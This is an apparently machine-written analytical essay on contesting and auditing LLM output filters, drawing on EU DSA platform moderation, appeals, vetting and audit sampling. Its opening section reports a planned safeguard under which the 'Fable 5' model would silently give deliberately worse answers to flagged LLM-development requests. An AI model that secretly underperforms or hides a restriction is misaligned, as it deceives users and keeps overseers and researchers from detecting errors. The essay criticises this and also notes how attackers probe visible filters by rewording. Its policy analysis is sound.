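Users can't contest a filter's decision if they don't know about it. Platforms usually tell people about deletions, but demotion is easier to hide because an author whose post reaches fewer people may assume that nobody liked it. Article 17 of the DSA therefore requires platforms to explain demotions as well as deletions. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that X had breached this requirement by making an account harder to find in searches without giving its owner proper reasons.

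Anthropic planned something close to silent demotion for Fable 5. The model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, announced limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Willison (2026) quoted a passage that gives examples such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would give deliberately less useful answers to flagged questions about training an LLM without telling the user, whereas flagged biology questions went to a weaker model and the user saw a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the LLM limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 300,000 degraded answers a day on a service with a billion daily exchanges.

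Protests began almost immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model "categorically misaligned" if it makes itself less intelligent without telling the user. Lambert's Interconnects post, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calls the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and treats the hidden filter as the damaging one.

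Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement, in which Anthropic said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and developers would receive a reason. The company apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic's original argument for a hidden safeguard had some merit. People can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until it is no longer blocked, so the company has to make the safeguard robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so have very few false positives. The same reasoning applies to any output filter. The more an attacker can learn from each block, the wider the safety margin has to be, and the more harmless requests the filter blocks.

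But users can't detect a hidden filter's mistakes, whereas they can work around a wrongful refusal they can see, as the blogger mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*. Such mistakes were likely because the code for training a small model looks much like the code for training a frontier model. Someone who received bad code would probably blame the model's ability or their own instructions. Researchers comparing models could have published wrong results, and professional testers were already struggling to tell which model had answered them, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim about false positives, because the people affected wouldn't have known they had anything to report.

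Later events also weaken the case for secrecy. By September, Anthropic had measured so few false positives from the visible version in this category that it was charging customers for early blocks there.

### What a reason should contain

Users who know why a post was removed can address that reason in their appeal. Someone who knows that a nudity rule triggered the removal of a breast cancer post can point to the exception for health awareness. Oversight Board member Nossel, writing in a personal capacity in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, recounts that the Board has pressed Meta to name the rule in each case. Nossel wants Claude's users to have notice, explanations and a way to contest unexplained refusals.

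Nossel also suggests that something like a model's visible chain of thought, the reasoning some models write out before they answer, could show why Claude declined. That might help when the model itself refuses, but it can't explain a block by the classifier, because the classifier is a separate system that may produce only a score and a category. A chatbot asked to explain the classifier's decision would be guessing. The company can honestly give the category, the rule behind it, and perhaps the part of the conversation that raised the score. Showing that part would help a user who asked a harmless question but whose attached file or saved memory set off the filter.

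Giving reasons for a block teaches attackers where the line is, but how much that matters depends on the harm. Someone who learns how to phrase an insult so that it passes gains very little, so a company can give full reasons for blocks on insults, sexual content and politics. For weapons, it can name just the category, which adds little to what an attacker already learns from the block. Anthropic has publicly named virology, toxicology and molecular design as topics that Fable 5 routes to a weaker model, so telling a virologist that the category was "biology" reveals nothing new to attackers, though it doesn't help the virologist much either.

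For some harms, a warning can replace the block. The Oversight Board accepted a warning screen on the Al-Shifa video, and a chatbot could likewise warn users before giving a graphic description. Zheng and colleagues, whose participants disliked flat refusals most, conclude that developers should focus on how a system declines rather than on detecting what the user intends. That is good advice when the reader is the person at risk, but not for weapons, because a warning won't deter someone who wants to build one.

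### An instant second check

Platforms take hours or days to review a removed post again, but software can recheck a blocked chat in seconds. Cunningham and colleagues' design already uses a larger classifier to check what a smaller one flags, before anything reaches the user. A company could add another check after the block, which would have cleared a question that the journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 the day after launch. The question, "What is protein?", triggered a switch to the weaker model.

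The check has to use a different classifier or more information than the original decision did. Otherwise it will usually repeat the result, as Meta's automated appeal over the Al-Shifa video did.

It also matters who starts the check. The hypothetical filter with a base rate of one in 100,000 blocks about a million permitted exchanges and 9,500 harmful ones a day. If a second classifier automatically checks every block and clears 90% of the permitted exchanges and 5% of the harmful ones, it prevents 900,000 wrongful blocks a day and lets through 475 more harmful answers. This is worthwhile if a missed harm is less than about 1,900 times as bad as a wrongful block.

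Suppose the check runs only when a user asks for it, and that every attacker asks but only one in five wrongly blocked users does. The check still lets through 475 harmful answers but reverses only 180,000 wrongful blocks, so it is worth running only if a missed harm is less than about 380 times as bad as a wrongful block. An appeal button is a poor trigger for an automatic recheck because the people the filter is meant to stop are the most likely to press it. The company should run the check on every block or on none. If a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, which may be true of biological weapons, the company shouldn't run this check.

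A second classifier trained on the same rules will repeat any mistake in them, as the human moderator did with the Kenyan slur. It can correct a misreading of the request, but someone has to notice when a rule is wrong.

### Human review of blocks and of bans

Users now have little more than a feedback button. OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* covers the Playground, a page where developers try out OpenAI's models. If the moderation system flags safe text, the developer can click a thumbs-down icon beside the warning and add a comment. OpenAI does not offer to reconsider the flag or promise a reply. It explains that flagging too much is better than missing something unsafe. This reasoning is more convincing for text about weapons than for rude jokes.

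Hiring enough reviewers for proper review would be less of an obstacle than finding enough who can judge a virology question. If 3% of blocked users appealed, as YouTube's users did in 2020, the company in the example would receive about 30,000 appeals a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 630 people working full days. TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU alone.

Reviewing a single blocked request rarely justifies the cost. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $5, more than four times the $1.13 that an average message is worth to its user. The answer would also come too late for most people. A review is therefore worth the money mainly when it exposes a fault that affects many other requests. A company could group blocked requests by topic, have staff read a sample from any group that attracts many complaints, and pause or retrain the filter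 if most of the complaints are justified. Meta's "appeals circuit breaker" works on the same principle. Attackers could flood such a system with false complaints, so staff should use complaints only to choose which requests to read, and base any changes to the filter on their own review.

Even if there is no answer to restore, a reviewer can approve the request for next time and delete the flag from the account's record. The filter will normally block the same request again, so the company would have to record the approval and let the request through. Deleting the flag matters at OpenAI, where an organisation can lose access after repeated flags.

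The case for human review is much stronger for bans. A ban stays in force until somebody changes it, the user can't get around it by rewording, and there is a record to examine. The survey used to value a message also found that losing chatbots for a year would cost the median user about $137. At that value, a $5 review is worthwhile if more than about one appeal in 27 is justified, and Anthropic overturned the ban in about one in ten appeals in the first half of 2026. The survey asked about losing every chatbot, so a user who can switch to another company loses less, but may also lose years of saved work.

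Anthropic's procedures already reflect the difference. According to its help page, a banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, a member of a paused organisation can request a review, and anyone who thinks a warning was a mistake can send an email. The page warns that replies are taking longer than usual, and it mentions no appeal against a single block. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also separates real-time blocks from warnings, suspensions and terminations. That separation is sensible as long as blocks don't count towards a ban. If they do, a user who appeals against the ban should be able to contest each block behind it, for the same reason that Meta cancelled the strikes along with the cartoon removals.

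Human review of appeals carries a privacy risk, because company staff would read private chats, perhaps about an illness or a crime. But an appeal can be less intrusive than current practice. OpenAI's staff already read some flagged conversations without asking, whereas an appeal can let the user choose which exchange to submit and see exactly what the reviewer will receive. Chat users can also normally supply the text themselves, which would avoid a problem that has severely limited outside review of suspended accounts, where platforms rarely supplied the content. However, people who don't trust the company won't appeal, so filtering on the topics they ask about will look more accurate than it is.

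### Access in advance

A company can also prevent wrongful blocks by checking beforehand who the user is. The closest equivalent on platforms is Meta's cross-check, which gives selected accounts extra human review. It probably spared those accounts many wrongful removals, but it also divided users into classes. In the hostage case, for example, cross-checked accounts got a head start of several weeks.

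According to Anthropic, its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that remain in place but are more permissive for biology. The program does not include Fable, but vetted biologists lose no capability as a result, because *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model.

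Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but since October vetted security teams can apply for one of three tiers of access with fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

Vetting lowers the share of questions that come from attackers. In an earlier example, one virology question in 5,000 came from an attacker and a missed harm was 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, so the company should block every such question. Suppose vetting admits 80% of honest researchers and 5% of attackers, and everyone asks equally many questions. Then only about one in 80,000 questions from vetted users comes from an attacker, so the company should answer them. A filter could not achieve this by reading the questions more accurately, because both groups may use the same words.

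Vetting makes things worse for honest researchers who are left out. In the same example, the attackers' share of questions from unvetted users rises to about one in 1,050, which justifies an even stricter filter for those users. Mythos is available to vetted organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may find it hard to qualify. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the worry that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal against rejection would reduce this power. A rejected application is much better suited to an appeal than a blocked answer, because it is a single decision with documents behind it and may determine thousands of later blocks.

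Some attackers will pass the vetting and face a weaker filter, but the company will know the identity they gave and can monitor what they do. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. For organisations that can't allow this, Anthropic is developing a system that monitors data in the customer's own storage. Until it is ready, eligible security customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic keeps none of their data can continue that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Verified users therefore avoid many wrongful blocks, but most give up some privacy.

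### What the DSA requires

European law gives social media users most of these rights, but the rights apply only to particular kinds of service. The duty to give reasons, in Article 17, applies to hosting services, which store information that users supply. If a hosting service removes or demotes that information, stops payments, or suspends a service or an account because the information was illegal or broke its terms, it must explain the decision. The explanation must state the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

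Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public at the users' request. Article 20 requires platforms to offer a free complaint system and bars them from deciding complaints by automation alone. Article 21 lets users take the same disputes to a certified outside body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

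The DSA defines search engines separately from hosting services and online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine does not by itself give users a right to reasons, complaints or outside review. It must still meet some general duties that apply to all intermediary services. Article 14 requires it to explain in its terms how it moderates content, including by algorithm, and to apply restrictions with regard for users' fundamental rights. Article 12 requires a point of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools, so a blocked user can reach a person, but that person does not have to rule on the user's complaint.

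Chatbots have other features, however, and the articles may apply to those:

| Decision | Reasons (Article 17) | Complaint and outside review (Articles 20 and 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a chat that a user shared publicly | Yes | Yes, unless public sharing is only a minor feature |
| Banning an account over what the user wrote | Probably, if storing chats counts as hosting | Only if the service is an online platform |
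| Blocking an answer in a private chat | Probably not | No |

The last row depends on who supplied the information. Article 17 protects what the user provides, and the model wrote the answer. A user could argue that the block was a response to the question, and that refusing to answer suspends the service "in part". OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service in its own reports, which gives the argument some support, but it stretches an article written for stored posts and accounts. Even if the argument succeeded, the user would get an explanation but no appeal, because a private chat doesn't spread anything to the public.

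Banned users may also have a right to human intervention under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The article restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and it usually grants this right where it allows such decisions. Losing an account that one's work depends on might qualify as a significant effect, but losing one answer rarely would.

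### Outside boards and internal courts

Several writers have proposed new institutions to review individual blocks, since the law leaves these largely to the companies. Much of the debate concerns Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it intends for the model. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, notes that Anthropic has not publicly described any equivalent of the Oversight Board's appeals.

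In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two Oversight Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), want AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. The company couldn't withdraw such a body's funding, its members would serve fixed terms and be removable only for cause, and some of its decisions would bind the company. They don't think Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of the company's directors, fills this role, because its governing agreement is secret and shareholders can override the Trust. The experience of Yoshino, Lemos and Nossel is relevant, even though they are recommending something very like the institution they belong to, which has been talking to other technology companies about advising them.

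In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) think the Board largely failed and propose an internal court instead. Any user could press a button to flag a refusal or another contested answer, and the model could flag cases where it was unsure how to apply its rules. Software would pick out unclear cases that affect many people. Five to seven full-time employees would choose which to hear, invite public comments and publish a reasoned ruling. The company would train later models on the rulings, and current models could consult them, so a few decisions would build up into something like common law.

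Darmon and Reed's main complaint about the Board is that its decisions affect few other posts. It has issued fewer than 250 in five years, and each applies only to identical posts in a similar context. Meta must obey the Board's rulings on individual posts, so Darmon and Reed overstate its weakness when they write that it can only make recommendations. They are right that these rulings change little among billions of decisions. The Board's recommendations could change more, but Meta can refuse them.

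Their proposal concerns the model's behaviour, but it may suit an output filter even better. Anthropic's classifiers learn from their own written constitution. Biology fallbacks fell sharply after the August rewrite, which shows that a change in the rules can affect many filtering decisions, although Anthropic made that change without a court.

It is less clear that such a court should sit inside the company. Darmon and Reed argue that judges need technical knowledge and that outsiders can't alter a model's weights. But an outside body could rule that a category is too broad and leave the retraining to the company, much as a court can order a factory to cut its emissions without specifying how. Employees on an internal court would also be judging their own employer's caution, and the company has commercial reasons both to block less and to avoid a scandal. Darmon and Reed do allow for outside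 or even elected members later. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would involve the public through a "People's AI Constitution Council".

Published precedents, like detailed reasons, can help attackers. A ruling on which questions about a toxin are acceptable would show an attacker what to ask, so a court for weapons filters would have to keep parts of its rulings secret, which would make them much less useful to users. Rulings on political criticism or satire pose little of this risk. These cases are also the best suited to an outside body, because the company may have its own reasons to avoid offending a government.

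Darmon and Reed suggest ignoring an issue until a minimum number of users have flagged it. That would keep the caseload manageable but also exclude mistakes that affect small groups, such as virologists or speakers of a minor language. A fairer test would be the share of a group's requests that the filter blocks. By that measure, 50 complaints from a field of 200 researchers would count for more than 5,000 from a hundred million people asking about homework.

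## Which audit mechanisms suit output filtering

Auditors have to search for the harms an LLM filter misses, because appeals will reveal almost none of them. Someone who asked for help with a weapon and got it won't complain, and nobody else sees the chat.

An auditor can estimate a filter's precision by re-reviewing a random sample of blocked exchanges, as Meta does with removed posts. To estimate how much harm the filter missed, the auditor has to sample the exchanges it allowed, which takes far more work.

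### Sampling what the filter blocked

The hypothetical filter in the earlier projection handles a billion exchanges a day. It blocks 1,009,490 of them, of which 9,500 are harmful, and it misses another 500 harmful ones. If an auditor judges 10,000 randomly chosen blocked exchanges, about 94 will be harmful. The estimated precision would then be 0.94%, with a 95% range of about 0.75% to 1.13%. At two minutes per exchange, the work would take one person about eight weeks.

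The same sample also gives the false positive rate. The company's logs record how many exchanges the filter blocked, so the auditor can calculate that about a million blocks, or about 0.1% of all traffic, were wrongful.

The auditor should judge each block twice, first on whether it followed the company's rule and then on whether the request was dangerous. If auditors apply only the company's rule, they will repeat any mistake in it, as Meta's moderator did with the Kenyan slur. The second question is harder because the auditor often can't tell what the user intended, so the results should include a "can't tell" category.

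### Sampling what the filter allowed

A random sample of a million allowed exchanges would contain 0.5 missed harms on average, and about three in five such samples would contain none. One person reading an exchange a minute would need more than eight years of full-time work to finish the sample.

Finding nothing is still informative if the sample is large enough. If a share p of allowed exchanges is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains no harmful ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

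upper 95% bound = 3 / n

A clean sample of a million therefore means at most about three exchanges per million are harmful, or 3,000 a day. Since the filter catches about 9,500 a day, its recall is at least about 76%. A clean sample of 10,000 is almost useless, because the filter could still be missing 300,000 harmful exchanges a day, for a recall of only 3%.

Reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the real misses. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless exchange in 10,000 as harmful, they will report about 100 missed harms in a million exchanges that probably contain one or none. Several people should therefore check every apparent miss independently.

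An auditor can save a lot of reading by sampling more heavily where the classifier's score was just below the threshold. Suppose the 500 missed harms fall into two score bands:

| Score | Allowed exchanges | Missed harms | Exchanges sampled | Harms in sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1 million | 400 | 100,000 | 40 |
| Everything lower | 998 million | 100 | 100,000 | 0.01 |

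The auditor finds about 40 harms in 200,000 exchanges, but dividing one number by the other would overstate the rate of missed harm about 400 times. The sample has to be reweighted, so that each band counts in proportion to its real size:

missed harms = sum over all bands of (exchanges in the band × harmful share of that band's sample)

Each sampled exchange in the upper band represents ten in that band, so finding 40 missed harms in the sample gives an estimate of 400, with a range of roughly 280 to 520.

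The sample from the lower band will almost certainly contain no harms, so the estimate leaves out the 100 harms there. By the 3/n rule, the band could contain as many as 30,000 missed harms a day and still produce a clean sample. Weighted sampling therefore measures the harms that the classifier nearly caught, but not the ones it failed to recognise, such as the riddle about making hydrochloric acid.

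A second model can search the low-scoring exchanges for harmful ones the filter missed. If it independently finds 100 harmful exchanges and the filter had blocked 90 of them, the filter's recall is about 90%. This works only if the two models tend to miss different exchanges, and two models from the same company may well miss the same ones.

The auditor can also test the filter with requests already known to be harmful. If the auditor sends 300 and the filter stops them all, the 3/n rule puts its miss rate on requests of that kind below 1%. This test requires no access to private chats, and it can reveal that a filter is switched off. Test requests sent through Anthropic's contractor system could have exposed the eleven-month gap on the first day. But this kind of test measures recall only on attacks the auditor has thought of.

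### What audits under the DSA found

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the report must include recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most significant innovations, because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms published about themselves.

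The accounting firm KPMG compared 23 audit reports in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors gave a positive opinion on 79% of individual obligations and a negative one on 6%, down from 11% the year before. Even so, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall.

The auditors found many gaps in what platforms report about accuracy. KPMG lists transparency reports with no accuracy or error rates for automated moderation, published numbers that didn't match internal data, and calculation methods that nobody had documented or verified. Three services failed the requirement that includes accuracy figures for each language, and seven more passed with comments. These findings are about whether a figure exists and how the company produced it. KPMG's summary doesn't mention any auditor measuring an error rate by reviewing posts again.

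The DSA also requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately. KPMG reports that every service did so, relying mostly on processes and controls covered by other parts of the law. Meta's own figures suggest that one in ten Facebook removals is wrong, so a platform can apparently meet this standard even with that error rate.

Auditors distinguish between testing controls, or checking that a company's procedures exist and work, and substantive testing, or examining the results directly. For an output filter, a test of controls might confirm that a manager approves each change of threshold. Only a substantive test, such as the two samples described above, would show how often the filter is wrong. KPMG found that the DSA audit reports were inconsistent about which kind of test the auditors had used.

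The company being audited also has much influence over what counts as compliance. DSA Observatory notes that the first audits contained benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. In the audit report X (2025) published, X asserts that it complies, and the auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" about that claim. If an LLM company could define "false positive" in the same way, it could exclude every block in its safety margin from the count, and the auditor would confirm the result. A regulator should therefore define the rates.

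A good audit opinion is also weak evidence about a company's later figures. Snapchat had one of the two best overall results in KPMG's comparison, but its next transparency report gave values for accuracy, precision and recall that can't all describe the same items. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditor gave no overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. The audits therefore lack an overall conclusion on two services that regulators already have doubts about.

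### Who chooses the auditor

Companies hire and pay their own auditors under Article 37, so an auditor has a reason not to upset its client. The most troubling case is X, which changed auditors after its first, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report. Of 19 services with two rounds of audits, only AliExpress also changed auditors, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X's new auditor gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation, although its overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations.

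X should probably have failed at least one obligation, because Trujillo and colleagues found that it has left the millions of actions it takes under its own rules out of the DSA's public database since the database began. The new auditor may have noted this in a comment. None of this proves that X was looking for a more lenient auditor, but the rules allow a company to look for one.

Auditors can still fault the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting also audits Pornhub, which refuses to check the age of all its visitors. FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

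The incentive would be weaker if a regulator assigned the auditor, or if the company had to keep the same one for several years. Checking the auditor's work on an output filter also takes little effort, because a second team can label part of the same sample without seeing the first team's answers.

### Public records and researcher access

The DSA's public database records platforms' moderation decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found a median delay of about 18 days for TikTok and 31 days for X, although the European Commission says the database lets anyone follow decisions "almost in real time". A bigger limitation is that the entries describe a decision without identifying the post, so outsiders can count removals but can't check whether any of them was right.

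A similar database for LLM filters would have the same weakness, but daily counts would still be useful. Daily counts let Trujillo and colleagues see a two-day spike in YouTube's entries in November 2025 that a half-yearly total would have hidden. For Fable 5, daily counts of blocks by topic would have shown how many more coding requests the July classifier stopped.

Article 40 gives researchers access to data from the largest services. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes. Qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, can ask for data that is already publicly accessible on the service. Vetted researchers can request other data to study systemic risks, which are risks to society as a whole, and whether the company's measures against them work. AlgorithmWatch is using the vetted route to study whether Google's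 AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

Only the vetted route is likely to help with output filters, because hardly any chatbot data is public. That route has started slowly. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). KPMG found no negative audit opinions on Article 40, but auditors had tested it only to a limited extent. Access is subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets, according to Slaughter and May. An LLM company could invoke both to protect its filter logs.

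Researchers could still ask questions that a compliance auditor might not. For example, they could test whether a filter blocks criticism of some governments more than others, or whether patients ask the same question again after the filter blocks an answer.

### What ChatGPT's designation covers

ChatGPT was designated a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. Claude has no such designation. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo yearly independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data. Regulators can also force it to hand over data they need to check its compliance, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

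It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The 159.1 million figure counts users of its search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, gives the example of a local election. Asking for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

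There are arguments for wider coverage. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and asserts powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as such a system. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from its training, because it meets the same need for information. They cite a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries, so covering only answers that use search could exclude more than half of its answers.

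The narrow reading would be a serious problem for an audit of output filters, because the auditor might have no right to examine an exchange in which a model used only its training to answer a dangerous question about a toxin.

ChatGPT's first audit report would also not appear until around March 2028 if it follows the timetable of the first services that the Commission designated. Those services were designated in April 2023 and published their first reports about 19 months later. In the United States, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Those audits will reveal little about filter errors if auditors only check whether a company followed its own safety procedures.

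### Private chats and changing filters

Sampling allowed exchanges means that strangers read private conversations. For most users the risk is small. If auditors drew a million exchanges at random from a year's traffic of a billion a day, each exchange would have about a one in 365,000 chance of being read. But weighted sampling concentrates on exchanges that the filter nearly blocked, so auditors would read far more from doctors, crime novelists and people in distress. The company can reduce the intrusion by removing names and letting auditors work only on its own computers. It should also use test requests wherever they are sufficient.

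Auditors also can't sample text that the company has deleted. With a 30-day limit like the one for Mythos customers, an auditor who arrived in December would find nothing from the summer. It would be better for auditors to label a sample every week and keep only the labels than for the company to keep everything for a year, which would create a large store of private chats that someone could steal. For customers whose data the company doesn't keep at all, auditors would have to use test requests.

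Frequent changes to a filter are harder to deal with. Anthropic changed Fable's filters in July, August and September 2026, and a yearly average would describe none of those versions. For the same reason, Slaughter and May expect risk assessment to be more of a moving target for AI services than for traditional platforms. If a filter changed every week, a yearly sample of 10,000 blocks would include about 190 from each version. At a precision of 0.94%, fewer than two of those would be harmful, which is too few to compare versions.

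The auditor could instead run the same harmless and harmful test requests on every new version of the filter. The company would have to record which version made each decision, and the auditor would take a larger sample of real traffic after any big change. The test requests have to stay secret, or the company could train the filter to pass them.

### A minimum public report

An LLM company could publish most of what outsiders need in a short report. The table pairs each item with a failure in the platform record that shows why outsiders need it.

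| What to publish | Failure on platforms |
|---|---|
| Exchanges checked and blocked, by day | YouTube's actions numbered 170,000 in the public database and 30 million in its own report |
| Precision by category and language, with sample sizes | Nobody outside Meta can explain why Facebook has two precision figures, 96% and about 91% |
| Estimated recall by category and language, with the sampling method | TikTok's recall of 93.8% probably leaves out violations that nobody found |
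| False positive rate by users' field of work | Meta's software removed breast cancer awareness posts that its rules allowed, a fault that an overall average would hide |
| Dated changes to thresholds and rules | Meta lowered its thresholds in October 2023 and had not restored them by 11 December |

The report should count exchanges rather than users, because user numbers are less reliable. Trujillo and colleagues note that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Counting the exchanges that the filter checks would also reveal if it had stopped running on part of the traffic.

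A company can afford to measure precision for each category and language. Ten categories and 24 languages make 240 combinations, and labelling 400 blocks in each would give precision to within about five percentage points. The 96,000 labels would cost about $96,000 at two minutes each and $30 an hour. Some combinations will have fewer than 400 blocks, and the company should then report the smaller sample instead of leaving the cell empty. Trujillo and colleagues gave completeness the most weight when they scored platforms' reports, because nobody can reconstruct missing data later.

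The company can't measure recall as finely, since even a million random exchanges may contain no missed harms in any language. It could report one overall estimate from weighted sampling, with its upper bound. It could also translate the same harmful test requests into each language and report those results separately. It should label them as test results, because real attackers may phrase their requests differently.

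To measure the false positive rate by field, the company needs a rough idea of who is asking. It could sort sampled exchanges by subject, or use what verified customers have disclosed about their work. If virologists send 50,000 harmless questions a day and the filter blocks 5,000 of them, their false positive rate is 10%, a hundred times the average, but they account for only 0.5% of the million wrongful blocks.

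Some of these figures would help attackers. If a report showed that a weapons filter had a recall of 95% in English and 60% in Slovak, attackers would write in Slovak. For weapons, the company should give detailed recall figures to the auditor and the regulator, and publish them only after it has fixed the weakness. The dates and direction of threshold changes are safer to publish than the thresholds themselves. An attacker learns very little from precision and false positive rates, so the danger of misuse is a poor reason to withhold them.
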